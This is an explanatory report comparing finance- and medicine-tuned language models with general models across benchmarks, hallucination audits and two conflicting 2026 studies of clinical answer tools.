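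The tuned Llama also did well on XBRL, the machine-readable tags that companies attach to the figures in their accounts. It calculated financial ratios from the tagged data correctly 98.7% of the time, compared with 83.6% for GPT-4o. But this advantage did not carry over reliably to choosing tags. The tuned Llama scored slightly higher than GPT-4o (74.1% to 72.3%) on a tagging dataset that supplied training examples, but much lower (23.6% to 42.4%) on one that supplied none. The tuned Gemini still led on the second dataset, with 48.0%.

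On this evidence, tuning a small model still makes sense for a bank that sorts millions of headlines into fixed categories. Similar results appear outside finance. FinLoRA tested no models newer than early 2025, so it is unclear how large the advantage would be over the general models of late 2026.

### Finance questions that take an analyst hours

Classification tests are no longer very informative about the best general models. *FrontierFinance* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of 220 open-ended investment research queries, describes the narrower finance benchmarks as largely saturated. Recent tests instead involve the sort of work a junior analyst does, and the model can use search tools.

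*Finance Agent Benchmark* (Bigeard, Nashold and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 537 expert-written questions and gives them access to Google and to EDGAR, the US regulator's database of company filings. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 48.3%, at an average cost of $3.69 per answer. A year later, Claude Opus 4.7 had reached 64.4% on a revised version, according to Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1* (2026).

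Vals AI, the testing company behind the benchmark, then made the questions harder and the grading stricter in *Finance Agent v2* (2026). Some points on the rubric are "dealbreakers", and an answer that misses one gets no credit. As of June 2026, Gemini 3.5 Flash led with 57.9%, followed by Claude Fable 5 with 56.3%. The all-pass rate was below 46% for every model. The best models scored over 70% on summarizing filings and calculating simple figures from them, but no model scored above 23% on building a valuation model or analysing past acquisitions. The leaders were all general models, and stronger ones have come out since.

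Some of the failures are debatable. One sample question is whether the insurer Centene had to pay rebates to its policyholders in 2020 or 2025. The correct answer under the rubric is that it owed none. The model's answer was that Centene owed none when judged as a single company but did pay rebates through individual state plans, and it included the amounts. This answer lost points, though some analysts would prefer it.

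Models can stop improving on a benchmark while still getting many questions wrong. Vals AI retired *CorpFin* (2026), its test on long credit agreements, in August 2026 because scores had levelled off, but the top score, from Claude Opus 5, was only 73.2%.

### How often agents make up figures

Accuracy scores don't separate a missing figure from an invented one. *AgenticFinBench* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) measured hallucination directly. It ran 230 real user requests, most of them in Chinese, through 18 combinations of a model and a harness. An AI auditor checked each factual claim against the agent's trace, the record of what the agent had retrieved and calculated, and then against outside evidence. It counted a claim as a hallucination only if the trace did not support it and the outside evidence contradicted it. The auditor agreed with human financial experts about 92% of the time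 on both checks.

By this definition, between 0.03% and 2.38% of claims were hallucinations, depending on the combination. The share of responses with at least one hallucination was far higher, from 0.9% to 47.0%, because a financial report makes many claims. If 1% of claims are false and errors are independent, a report with 50 claims has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of containing at least one false claim. The second measure is more useful to someone about to invest on the basis of the report.

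An AI judge that scored the answers against a rubric without checking the facts ranked DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, running in a harness called Pi, first. But 41.7% of its responses contained a hallucination, and it dropped to fourth once the audit counted. GPT-6 Astra had the lowest hallucination rate, 0.9%. However, about 15% of its claims were true but had no support in the trace. The model had apparently relied on memory, which leaves users with nothing to check those claims against.

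Zhou and colleagues ran three models in each of three harnesses and measured how often the agents made true but unsupported claims. Differences between harnesses accounted for 28.6% of the variation, and differences between models for 8.8%. Harness and model each explained about the same small share of the variation in overall quality. Agents that had consulted financial data supported more of their claims, though Zhou and colleagues caution that this is only an association.

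Having the right data did not always prevent errors. In an analysis of the toy maker Pop Mart, Kimi K3, a general model from the Chinese company Moonshot, retrieved prices showing that the shares were down about 17% for the year but reported a gain of 16.6%.

The true error rates are higher than these figures, because mistakes that an agent repeats from its sources don't count as hallucinations. The test also doesn't compare any finance-tuned model with its base model, so it can't show whether financial training would reduce fabrication. Bloomberg's and FinLoRA's tests didn't measure this either.

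### What Bloomberg uses now

When BloombergGPT launched in 2023, Bloomberg's technology chief, Shawn Edwards, saw "tremendous value" in having the first large language model focused on finance and expected it to support many new applications, according to The Decoder's *BloombergGPT is a GPT-3 level language model for the financial industry*. Three years later, Wayne Barlow, who runs Bloomberg's Terminal products, said in an interview in A-Team Insight's *Inside Bloomberg's ASKB Roadmap* that BloombergGPT "was a research model and is actually not used at all" in those products.

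Bloomberg is now building an assistant called ASKB into the Terminal, its service for financial professionals. Barlow says that Bloomberg's products combine commercial models, open-weight models and some smaller in-house models, using each for the tasks it suits best. The TRADE's *Bloomberg embeds agentic AI into the Terminal* reports that ASKB bases its answers on Bloomberg's data and links them to the underlying documents. So Bloomberg still treats its data as its main advantage, but now gives general models access to the data instead of training one large model on it.

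Bloomberg also checks the output with software that, according to Barlow, can test whether a number in a summary came from the cited source. That should catch many invented figures, but a figure the model calculated, such as Pop Mart's return for the year, may not appear in any source, so the software would have to redo the calculation. Bloomberg doesn't publish its internal accuracy targets for ASKB or the results, so customers can't yet compare ASKB with a general model that has access to similar data.

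## Medical language models against general models and their own base models

Researchers have compared specialized and general models more often in medicine than in finance. Some have tested medical models against the base models they were built from, and a few have also counted fabrications. Most early comparisons used the same exam.

### The race on MedQA

MedQA is a set of questions in the style of the US Medical Licensing Examination, which doctors must pass before they can practise. Its English test set has 1,273 four-option questions, most of which describe a patient and ask about diagnosis or treatment. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, give 60% as the human passing score and 87% as the expert score.

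Google's general model Flan-PaLM scored 67.6% in 2022, and Google adapted it into Med-PaLM using examples prepared by five clinicians. Med-PaLM 2, built on a newer base model, scored 86.5% in 2023. OpenAI's GPT-4, released the same year, scored 81.4% with five example questions in its prompt, so the medical model was initially about five points ahead.

Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, reversed that order without changing GPT-4's weights. In their method, Medprompt, GPT-4 first answers MedQA's training questions and writes out its reasoning, and the software keeps only the questions GPT-4 got right. For each test question, the software finds the five most similar questions in this collection by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a text is about. The prompt contains those five questions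 with GPT-4's reasoning, followed by the test question. GPT-4 answers five times, with the options in a new order each time, and the software takes the most common answer. Shuffling helps because models tend to favour certain positions in a list.

GPT-4 scored 90.2% with Medprompt, making 27% fewer errors than Med-PaLM 2. Having the model write out its reasoning added 3.4 points, while including examples and voting over shuffled options added 2.2 points each. These gains depend on the order in which the team added the steps. GPT-4 also did better with its own explanations in the prompt (86.9%) than with those experts wrote for Med-PaLM 2 (83.8%).

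This leaves open whether medical tuning was useful, because the two systems had different base models and the study did not test Medprompt on Med-PaLM 2. Medprompt also used medical exam questions, but in the prompt rather than for training. Nearly all the authors worked at Microsoft, which sells access to GPT-4, and one worked at OpenAI. Still, the study showed that a hospital or software company could get a leading score from a general model without training anything.

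The elaborate prompting was soon unnecessary. *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) reported that o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained to reason before answering, scored 96.0% on the test with no examples, and that adding five examples lowered the score. Google's next medical model, Med-Gemini, had reached 91.1% that year using web search.

| Year | System | Kind | MedQA score |
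|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Flan-PaLM | General | 67.6% |
| 2023 | Med-PaLM 2 | Medical | 86.5% |
| 2023 | GPT-4, five examples | General | 81.4% |
| 2023 | GPT-4 with Medprompt | General | 90.2% |
| 2024 | Med-Gemini | Medical, with web search | 91.1% |
| 2024 | o1-preview | General | 96.0% |
| 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen 3.7 Plus | General | 94.7% |
| 2026 | MedGemma 27B | Medical | 92.0% |
| 2026 | Qwen 3.5 9B | General | 91.9% |

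The years refer to the tests, except that MedGemma, Google's open-weight medical model, dates from 2025. The 2026 scores come from Nananukul and Kejriwal, who tested no Claude or Gemini models, so these scores aren't evidence that the best general models have got worse since o1-preview.

MedQA can no longer separate good models from one another. MedGemma 27B scored the same as Qwen 3.5 9B, a general model a third its size. Some of the remaining errors may come from flaws in the official answers. Nananukul and Kejriwal found 107 questions, across MedQA and three similar tests, that all twelve of their main models got wrong. They had a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, review the official answers to those questions, and it judged 65 of them wrong, outdated or ambiguous.

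### How much the scores owe to memory and to the answer options

MedQA is public, so a model may have seen its questions in training. To check for this, Nori and colleagues tested o1-preview on Japan's national medical exam of February 2024, which took place after the model's knowledge cutoff. The model scored 98.2% on 275 questions in Japanese. The passing score is usually around 80%. This shows that o1-preview could answer exam questions it had not seen, even if it remembered some from MedQA.

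Nananukul and Kejriwal, who ran their models in September 2026, used a different check. They showed each model only the four answer options and asked it to reconstruct the question. Four drug names usually aren't enough to guess a particular patient's details, so a match suggests that the model has seen the question before. It isn't proof, because a model can sometimes infer the question from distinctive options. Qwen 3.7 Plus reconstructed 26.8% of the questions, the two MedGemma models 17.9% and 15.5%, and the weakest model 9.3%.

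The models did better on the questions they could reconstruct, averaging 88.4% against 81.0% on the rest. If memory caused the whole difference, it would add about two points (0.25 × 7.4) to the overall score of a model that reconstructs a quarter of the questions. The true effect could be smaller, since easy questions are probably also easier to reconstruct. It could also be larger, because a model's training data may have included questions that it can't reconstruct. But on this evidence, contamination doesn't explain how models got from 67.6% to about 95%.

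Removing the answer options and having the models write their own answers made far more difference, lowering average accuracy from 82.3% to 50.9%. Claude Sonnet 5 graded the answers, and a veterinarian who reviewed 50 of its grades agreed with 49. Part of the drop comes from questions that make no sense without options, such as one that asks for "the true statement" about a child's molar. Even so, a doctor with a patient has no list of four options, so the multiple-choice scores are weak evidence of how well a model would do without one.

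The two medical models lost the most accuracy when the answer options were removed. MedGemma 4B dropped 40.0 points and MedGemma 27B dropped 37.6. With options, MedGemma 27B scored about 86%, slightly ahead of the general model Mistral Large 3 at about 85%. The study's figures for accuracy and points lost imply that without options, MedGemma 27B fell to about 49% and Mistral Large 3 to about 57%.

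Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that medical training makes models depend more on the options. They may be right, but they did not test whether Gemma 3, the general model behind MedGemma, drops just as far. The pattern also weakened on MedBullets, a set of more recent cases, where two small general models lost more than either MedGemma model.

Across all four tests, each developer's larger model beat its smaller one by an average of 8.7 points. This matters to hospitals that can't send patient records to an outside company and need a model that runs on their own machines. MedGemma 4B scored higher overall than general models with 8 and 20 billion parameters. But on the tests other than PubMedQA, whose answers are always yes, no or maybe, the gap between larger and smaller models grew from 10.1 to 13.4 points when the answer options were removed. A hospital that relied on multiple-choice scores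 would therefore underestimate how much worse a small model performs.

### Medical models against their own bases

*Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) compared seven medical language models with the base models they were built from. Most had been made by training the base model further on PubMed articles. On exam-style questions, with three examples in the prompt, the medical models did significantly better than their base models in 12.1% of comparisons and significantly worse in 38.2%, with no significant difference in the rest.

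An extended version, *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, covers ten medical models and adds questions about clinical notes, which are full of abbreviations and broken grammar and very different from published research. The study also fine-tuned both models in each pair on a test's training questions and compared them again.

| Questions and method | Medical model better | Tie | Medical model worse |
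|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge, no examples | 9.0% | 56.2% | 34.8% |
| Medical knowledge, three examples | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
| Clinical notes, no examples | 28.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| Clinical notes, three examples | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |
| Medical knowledge, both models fine-tuned | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |
| Clinical notes, both models fine-tuned | 6.7% | 90.7% | 2.7% |

Jeong and colleagues tested whether a difference in accuracy was significant by drawing 10,000 random samples of the test questions, with repeats allowed, and calculating the difference for each sample. They counted a win or a loss only if the middle 95% of those differences were all above zero or all below it.

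The medical models' worst result, on clinical notes with three examples in the prompt, comes from just 30 comparisons, with ten models tested on three datasets. The medical models won 8, tied 5 and lost 17 (56.7%). Two of the datasets test whether a model can work out what an abbreviation stands for, and the third tests whether it can tell if one statement follows from another. The team left out datasets with full-length notes because three examples would not have fitted in most of the models' prompts. The result therefore shows that medical training often failed to help with short clinical texts, but not how the models would handle a whole patient record.

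Many of the losses seem to have come from the format of the medical models' answers. The main tests required an exact match with the right option, so answers that rambled or repeated the list of options got no credit. When the researchers forced every model to choose a letter, the share of losses on medical knowledge with three examples fell from 38.2% to 14.6%, while wins barely changed, at 11.2%. On clinical notes, losses fell less, from 56.7% to 43.3%. This fits the finding by Zhang, Mai and Flek that continued pretraining can make a model worse at following instructions. Badly formatted answers don't show a gap in medical knowledge, but they are still failures for a hospital that feeds a model's answers into other software.

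The fine-tuning results suggest that medical training did teach the models something. When both models in a pair were fine-tuned on a test's own questions, the medical version never did significantly worse on medical knowledge. But the average gain was only 1.6 points, and nine in ten comparisons on clinical notes were ties.

### How a shared prompt inflated earlier claims

Most of these medical models were released with claims that they beat general models. In the original papers, some developers did not compare their model with its own base model, and none tested whether the differences were statistically significant. Developers also typically gave every model the same prompt.

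Language models are sensitive to trivial details of a prompt, so Jeong and colleagues searched for the best prompt for each model separately. They combined 11 prompt formats with 10 sets of three examples, tried all 110 combinations on practice questions, and used the best one for the real test. If a model's developer had recommended a format, they kept that format and varied only the examples.

The choice of prompt can change whether a medical model appears better than its base model, as it did with Clinical Camel, which is based on Llama 2. On one set of questions, Clinical Camel did best with asterisks around the word "Question" and an equals sign after it, while Llama 2 did best with three hash marks before the word and a colon after it. When prompts were chosen separately for each model, Clinical Camel beat Llama 2 on none of the medical-knowledge tests and lost on 36.4% of them. When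 both models used the prompts chosen for Clinical Camel, it won on 54.5% and lost on none.

This can happen without dishonesty, because a team building a medical model will naturally adjust its prompt until the model works well, and may then run the base model with the same prompt.

Ignoring chance also inflates the medical models' results. Across all the medical models, they won 9.0% of comparisons on medical knowledge when prompts contained no examples. That share rose to 74.2% when the researchers chose prompts only for the medical models and counted any higher score as a win. Doing the same on clinical notes raised the share from 28.0% to 60.0%. The study did not rerun each original evaluation, so it doesn't establish how much any particular claim was inflated, but it does show that ordinary testing habits could have produced most of the apparent advantage.

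Some of the researchers also worked at Abridge, which sells AI note-taking software to hospitals, or at Mistral AI, which makes general models. BioMistral, which other researchers had adapted from a Mistral model, was the only medical model that consistently beat its base model.

### Newer medical models do better

Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Medmarks*. They ran 61 models, including six recent medical models, on 30 public medical benchmarks. Software can check the answers on 19 of the benchmarks, and AI judges grade the open-ended answers on the rest.

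Because the benchmarks use different scoring scales, Medmarks ranks models by a weighted mean win rate. Roughly, this measures how often a model beats the others in the study, averaged over the benchmarks, with some benchmarks counting more than others. A win rate of 0.502 doesn't mean the model got 50.2% of the questions right. A model's win rate can also change when other models are added to the comparison, even if its own answers stay the same.

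The table shows win rates on the benchmarks that software can check.

| Medical model | Base model | Medical model's win rate | Base model's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | Gemma 3 4B | 0.378 | 0.321 |
| MedGemma 27B | Gemma 3 27B | 0.502 | 0.461 |
| AntAngelMed 100B | Ling Flash 2.0 | 0.552 | 0.517 |
| Baichuan-M2 32B | Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.552 | 0.500 |
| Baichuan-M3 235B | Qwen3 235B Thinking | 0.598 | 0.603 |

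The MedGemma results are the clearest evidence that medical training helped, since both sizes beat their base models on most of the benchmarks. The AntAngelMed result is doubtful because another table in the same paper gives 0.489 for the medical model and 0.487 for its base, which would make the gain negligible.

The results for the Baichuan models, from a Chinese company, are harder to interpret. Unlike its base, Baichuan-M2 is a reasoning model, so its gain may have come more from reasoning training than from medical training. A newer general model of similar size, Qwen3 30B, scored slightly higher on the checkable benchmarks (0.559), though M2 led on the open-ended ones (0.476 to 0.413). Baichuan-M3 scored slightly lower than its base on the checkable benchmarks but clearly higher on the open-ended ones (0.568 to 0.516). It also cost less to run, because its base wrote much longer reasoning.

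General frontier models still led overall. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first on the checkable benchmarks with 0.663, followed by GPT-5.1 with 0.640. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 took the first two places on the open-ended benchmarks, and Baichuan-M3 was third, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. An OpenAI model helped grade every open-ended benchmark, which may have favoured OpenAI's own models but would not explain Baichuan-M3's good result.

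Grading is one likely reason why Medmarks found gains where Jeong and colleagues mostly did not. Warner and colleagues noticed that smaller and medically tuned models were more likely to ignore formatting instructions, so they wrote a more lenient grader that accepts a letter, the text of the answer or both. This removes much of the penalty that older medical models had received. Another likely reason is that the medical models were newer, and Warner and colleagues left out those they considered badly outdated. However, they chose a prompt for each benchmark, not for each model, so the study doesn't rule out the prompt effects that Jeong and colleagues measured. Medical developers may also have trained on practice questions that come with some of the benchmarks, as the makers of the older Med42 models did.

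The authors had an interest in the result. Several work at Sophont, a start-up that builds medical models, and others work at Prime Intellect, which provides tools for training models and gave the project free computing credits. The paper also promotes eight of its benchmarks as material for training medical models. However, the benchmarks and code are public, so others can check the results.

*BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 87 tasks that use real clinical text, such as health records and online consultations, in nine languages. MedGemma 27B averaged 40.8 out of 100 and its base, Gemma 3 27B, averaged 39.9, a difference that could be due to chance. Other medical models did worse than their bases. HuatuoGPT-o1 72B scored 41.0 against 41.6 for its base, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model tuned for medicine scored 20.2 against 29.0.

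Some of these weaknesses again involved difficulty following the task. With five examples in the prompt, the medical model OpenBioLLM 8B's score rose from 14.2 to 33.1, the largest improvement among the 95 models. MedGemma 27B reached 52.0 with examples, close to GPT-4o at 52.6. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest score, 55.5, so no model was close to mastering the tasks.

*An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, written by MedGemma's developers, reports that larger models often did better but that MedGemma performed well for its size, especially on medical images. The most expensive model in the comparison cost about 500 times as much to run as MedGemma 4B. MedGemma lost only a little on general tests, so medical training need not much harm a model's other abilities.

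The better choice may also depend on the task. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 5,000 questions in *Aligning Clinical Needs and AI Capabilities*. They found that medical models tended to be better at diagnosis, while general models were often better at supporting treatment decisions, holding a conversation and summarizing. All the models struggled to predict how long a patient would stay in hospital, but hospitals can use narrower prediction models for that.

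### Do medical models fabricate less?

The studies that looked at fabrication directly give little support to the claim that medical models do less of it.

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, compared seven general models with four medical ones. The median general model gave answers free of hallucination 76.6% of the time, and the median medical model did so 51.3% of the time. Physicians in the study also marked errors in models' answers about published patient cases. One answer wrongly included an irregular pulse among the emergency department findings.

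The 25-point gap is large, but medical training may not have caused it. The first version of the paper, from 2025, compared medical models including Meditron and MedAlpaca, both from 2023, with general models including o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which were then new. Among the general models, the older ones also tended to hallucinate more. Kim and colleagues define a medical hallucination as "any instance in which a model generates misleading medical content", which covers faulty reasoning as well as invented facts. Their result is therefore close to a measure of general competence. It would have been a good reason to avoid those medical models in 2025, but it doesn't show that training on medical text makes a model fabricate more.

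*MedVH* tested models that answer questions about medical images. The medical models scored higher than general ones on standard medical tasks but hallucinated more. Developers had fine-tuned the medical models on small datasets. If almost every training example has a confident answer, a model may learn to answer even when the image doesn't show the subject of the question. That would raise its score on ordinary questions but make it less reliable on misleading ones.

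General models also hallucinate often. In *MHB*, Lu, Liu and colleagues tested leading models on long patient conversations and complex case reports and found hallucination rates between 29.1% and 59.0%. Several of the researchers work at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company. These rates aren't comparable with those Kim and colleagues reported, because the tasks and definitions differ.

Jeong and colleagues isolated the effect of medical training on accuracy, but none of these three studies isolates its effect on fabrication in text. MedGemma and Gemma 3 would be an obvious first pair to test, since both have open weights and MedGemma has already shown some gain in accuracy. The test would need to record abstentions as well as false statements.

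## Clinical answer tools: two 2026 studies with opposite results

Doctors are more likely to choose between a general chatbot and a specialized product that answers clinical questions and lists its sources than between a medical model and its base model. Two such products are OpenEvidence, which is free for US clinicians and carries advertising, and UpToDate Expert AI, which comes with a subscription to the medical reference work UpToDate. In June 2026, researchers at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, reported that general models gave better answers than either product. Later that month, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) reported in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* that physicians preferred OpenEvidence to general models.

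Both studies compared whole products, and the general models could search the web in both. Outsiders don't know how OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI work internally, so neither study can show whether specialized weights help.

### The NYU study

Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) posted a first version of the NYU study in December 2025, titled *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*. It used two public tests and no human raters. A referee for Nature Medicine objected to this, and the team added ratings by clinicians. The journal's *Peer Review File* (2026) contains the exchange and many of the final results.

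On 500 MedQA questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 97.4%, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate Expert AI 88.4%, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. The gap was wider on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of realistic health conversations, each with its own grading rubric. GPT-5.2 scored 88.0%, Gemini 79.3% and Claude Opus 4.6 77.0%, while OpenEvidence scored 62.6% and UpToDate 61.3%.

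These two results are weak evidence. Both tests are public, so the general models may have trained on them. OpenAI made both HealthBench and the model that scored highest on it. The three general models also graded the HealthBench answers, including their own, by majority vote. They also had the advantage of being tested later. During the review, the team replaced its original general models with newer ones and ran them in February 2026, but it seems to have kept the clinical products' answers to these two tests from the previous autumn.

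The clinicians' ratings are better evidence, and the team came to treat them as its main result. The team took 100 questions that clinicians had typed into NYU Langone's private GPT service at work. The questions had never been public, so contamination was not a concern. Twelve clinicians rated answers from six systems, the sixth being Google's free search summary, AI Overview, without knowing which system had written each answer. Three clinicians scored each answer from 1 to 4 on correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, which made 1,800 ratings (100 × 6 × 3).

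The referee later asked what kinds of mistakes the systems had made, so the team sorted 101 notes that raters had written about low-scoring answers. The table shows each system's average rating and, for four of the problems, how many notes mentioned each one.

| System | Average rating (1–4) | Factual error | Safety-critical omission | Disorganized | Unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
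| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 | 7 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 | 4 | 12 | 13 | 2 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

All twelve clinicians ranked the general models above the clinical products, which did about as well as Google's free summaries. OpenEvidence scored lowest for clarity, at 2.84, and the team concluded that "its weakness was communication, not knowledge".

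The notes support only part of that conclusion. Raters noted about as many factual errors for OpenEvidence as for GPT-5.2 and Claude, but three times as many safety-critical omissions, which are more than a problem of style. The counts are only a rough guide because the notes were optional and the team devised the categories after reading them.

### Fabrication, harm and refusals

Raters could flag any answer as harmful or as containing a hallucination. The rates of these flags did not differ significantly between the systems (p = 0.55 for harm and p = 0.42 for hallucination), so the general models' higher ratings don't mean that they fabricated less.

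This also doesn't show that the six systems were equally safe. The team used Cochran's Q, which tests whether some systems get more flags than others on the same questions. The reported values, 4.00 and 5.00, are consistent with raters flagging only a handful of the 600 answers. With so few flags, the test could easily miss a real difference. A system that hallucinates in 3% of its answers would still have about a 5% chance of answering 100 questions without a hallucination (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). OpenEvidence receives more than a million questions a day from US physicians, so a 3% rate would mean more than 30,000 faulty answers a day.

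UpToDate refused to answer 19% of the questions, Google's summaries 6%, and the other four systems between 1% and 3%. UpToDate's low average rating may therefore depend on how the raters scored refusals. If each refusal got a 1 on every dimension, UpToDate's actual answers would have averaged about 3.68, roughly level with Gemini. A hospital that worries most about wrong answers might rank the systems differently from the NYU raters.

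### Physicians compare OpenEvidence with general models

Feng and colleagues used 620 questions, covering 30 specialties, that physicians had sent to OpenEvidence during one week in June 2026. They had Claude Opus 4.6 reword the questions slightly to remove identifying details. The study compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. For each question, a physician in the relevant specialty saw two answers side by side, without the names of the systems, and judged which was better on each of five dimensions, or whether they were about equal. In all, 149 physicians made 1,156 comparisons.

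The main measure is the win difference:

win difference = (wins − losses) / comparisons

The win difference runs from −100%, for a system that always loses, to 100%, for one that always wins. For example, when physicians compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5 on accuracy, they preferred OpenEvidence 45.0% of the time and GPT-5.5 14.7% of the time, and rated the two about equal the other 40.3% of the time. OpenEvidence's win difference was therefore 45.0 − 14.7 = 30.3 points. The table averages each system's win differences against its three rivals, using only the physicians who saw the answers without citations.

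| Dimension | OpenEvidence | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +24.7 | −2.1 | −1.5 | −21.1 |
| Clinical utility | +29.6 | +3.5 | −13.7 | −19.4 |
| Source quality | +38.8 | −2.7 | −14.1 | −22.1 |
| Completeness | +30.9 | +3.1 | −3.8 | −30.2 |
| Ease of verification | +26.2 | +0.5 | −8.6 | −18.0 |

OpenEvidence came first on all five dimensions, and chance is a very unlikely explanation (p < 0.001 for each). Its 24.7-point win difference on accuracy measures physicians' preferences, not how much more often it was right. Physicians preferred it to Claude on accuracy in 38.1% of comparisons, and in the rest they saw no difference or preferred Claude. When Feng and colleagues counted only "much better" ratings as wins, the accuracy difference fell to 9.6 points.

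A paired comparison also can't show how often either answer was wrong, because a tie can mean that both answers were correct or that both were dangerous. The physicians did not flag fabrications or harmful advice, so the study has no data to compare with the NYU flags.

The physicians took a median of 127 seconds per comparison to read two answers and make five judgements. A specialist can notice many errors in that time but can't check many references, so the accuracy ratings reflect how accurate an answer seemed to a specialist on a quick reading.

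OpenEvidence's largest lead was on source quality, which is odd because these physicians saw no citations. Some answers name a guideline in the text, which the physicians could judge. But physicians who liked an answer overall may also have rated it higher on every dimension. In a separate group of physicians who did see the citations, OpenEvidence's lead was larger, at 59.3 points on source quality and 35.7 on accuracy. The citations may have helped this group judge the answers. They may also have revealed which answers came from OpenEvidence, which is why Feng and colleagues treated this comparison as secondary.

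Answer length probably explains part of GPT-5.5's poor result, since its answer was shorter in 83.4% of its comparisons. Length doesn't explain OpenEvidence's success, because its accuracy win difference was 17.2 points even when its answer was shorter. Claude and Gemini were both below −20 when their answers were shorter.

### Why the results might differ

| Feature | NYU clinician ratings | Feng and colleagues |
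|---|---|---|
| Questions | 100 from NYU Langone's GPT service | 620 from OpenEvidence |
| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Access to OpenEvidence | Web browser, February 2026 | Programming interface (API), June 2026 |
| Raters | 12, with no known matching by specialty | 149, matched by specialty |
| Rating method | Each answer separately, from 1 to 4 | Two answers side by side |
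| Agreement between raters (0 = chance, 1 = perfect) | 0.10 to 0.20 | 0.09 to 0.38 |
| Available to the public | Rubric and sample questions | All questions, answers and ratings |

The rating methods can't explain the reversal by themselves. A side-by-side comparison can turn a small but consistent advantage into a large difference in wins, but it shouldn't change which system is rated higher. Different model versions don't explain it either, at least for the general models. Both studies tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, which finished well ahead of OpenEvidence in the first and well behind it in the second.

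The source of the questions better explains the opposite results. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), a news article on the dispute, quotes Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at a medical research centre. He described using OpenEvidence for simple lookups, such as a drug dose, and a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case. If other doctors do the same, each study tested its winner on the kind of question doctors already ask it. Feng and colleagues also left out follow-up questions and requests to translate, summarize or write documents, tasks that suit a general chatbot.

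The questions can't fully explain the opposite results, because both studies also used HealthBench. OpenEvidence trailed GPT-5.2 by 25 points on that benchmark in the NYU study. In the other study, physicians compared answers to 187 HealthBench questions and again preferred OpenEvidence, with an accuracy win difference of 14.1 points. The question samples and most of the models differed, but the biggest difference was that general models graded answers against a rubric in the NYU study, while specialists used their own judgement in the other.

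The choice of human raters may matter too. MIT researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi told Spichak that overall ratings favour frontier models because they are more fluent and conversational. A cardiologist rating answers about heart failure is probably less impressed by fluency than a doctor from another field. Nobody has tested this by giving the same answers to both kinds of rater.

Copying may also have damaged OpenEvidence's answers in the NYU study. The NYU team had no API access, so it had to collect them through a web browser. Feng and colleagues used the API to avoid the formatting and truncation problems that copying from a web page can cause. If copying spoiled the layout in the NYU study, that would explain some of the complaints about disorganized answers, but probably not the whole gap. Assuming the overall rating is a simple average of the four dimensions, OpenEvidence averaged about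 3.37 on the other three, still below every general model's overall rating. OpenEvidence may also have improved between February and June, but it doesn't publish version numbers.

Prompts are another possible cause. Feng and colleagues gave the general models each question with little extra instruction, and acknowledge that prompts tailored to each model might have improved the answers. An open web search can also return misleading pages. The comparison therefore fairly tests what a doctor gets from a general model with search turned on, but it doesn't show what a hospital could build with the same model and a good medical library.

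Raters in both studies often disagreed about individual answers. Feng and colleagues call most of their agreement figures "moderate to high", but values between 0.23 and 0.38 are lower than that description suggests. Low agreement makes a single rating unreliable, but averages over hundreds of ratings can still be reliable because random disagreements largely cancel out. Averaging doesn't remove a bias that most raters share, such as a preference for a tidy layout.

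### Conflicts of interest

Nature Medicine published the NYU study on 12 June 2026. Spichak reports that OpenEvidence responded by alleging "a massive undisclosed conflict of interest and irredeemable methodological flaws" and asking the journal for a retraction and a public apology. The company said the NYU team had asked for API access to build a competing product, and that the paper "coincidentally appeared" after OpenEvidence said no. Co-author Eric Oermann replied that the team stood by its results and had disclosed its relevant interests as NYU and the journal require.

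The public statements don't establish what happened. If the allegation is true, readers should have been told, and choices such as taking the questions from NYU's own GPT service would deserve closer scrutiny. But it would not explain why twelve clinicians who couldn't see the systems' names all ranked the general models higher.

Other critics focused on the evidence. UpToDate objected that the sample was small and that nobody could reproduce the results, and the NYU team has indeed not released the full set of questions. Beaulieu-Jones and Nemati argued in a Nature Medicine comment that the limited benchmarks restrict the conclusions that can be drawn from the study. That criticism applies most strongly to MedQA and HealthBench. Rodman and Ghassemi, who were not involved in the study, told Spichak that the ratings on real questions were its most compelling part.

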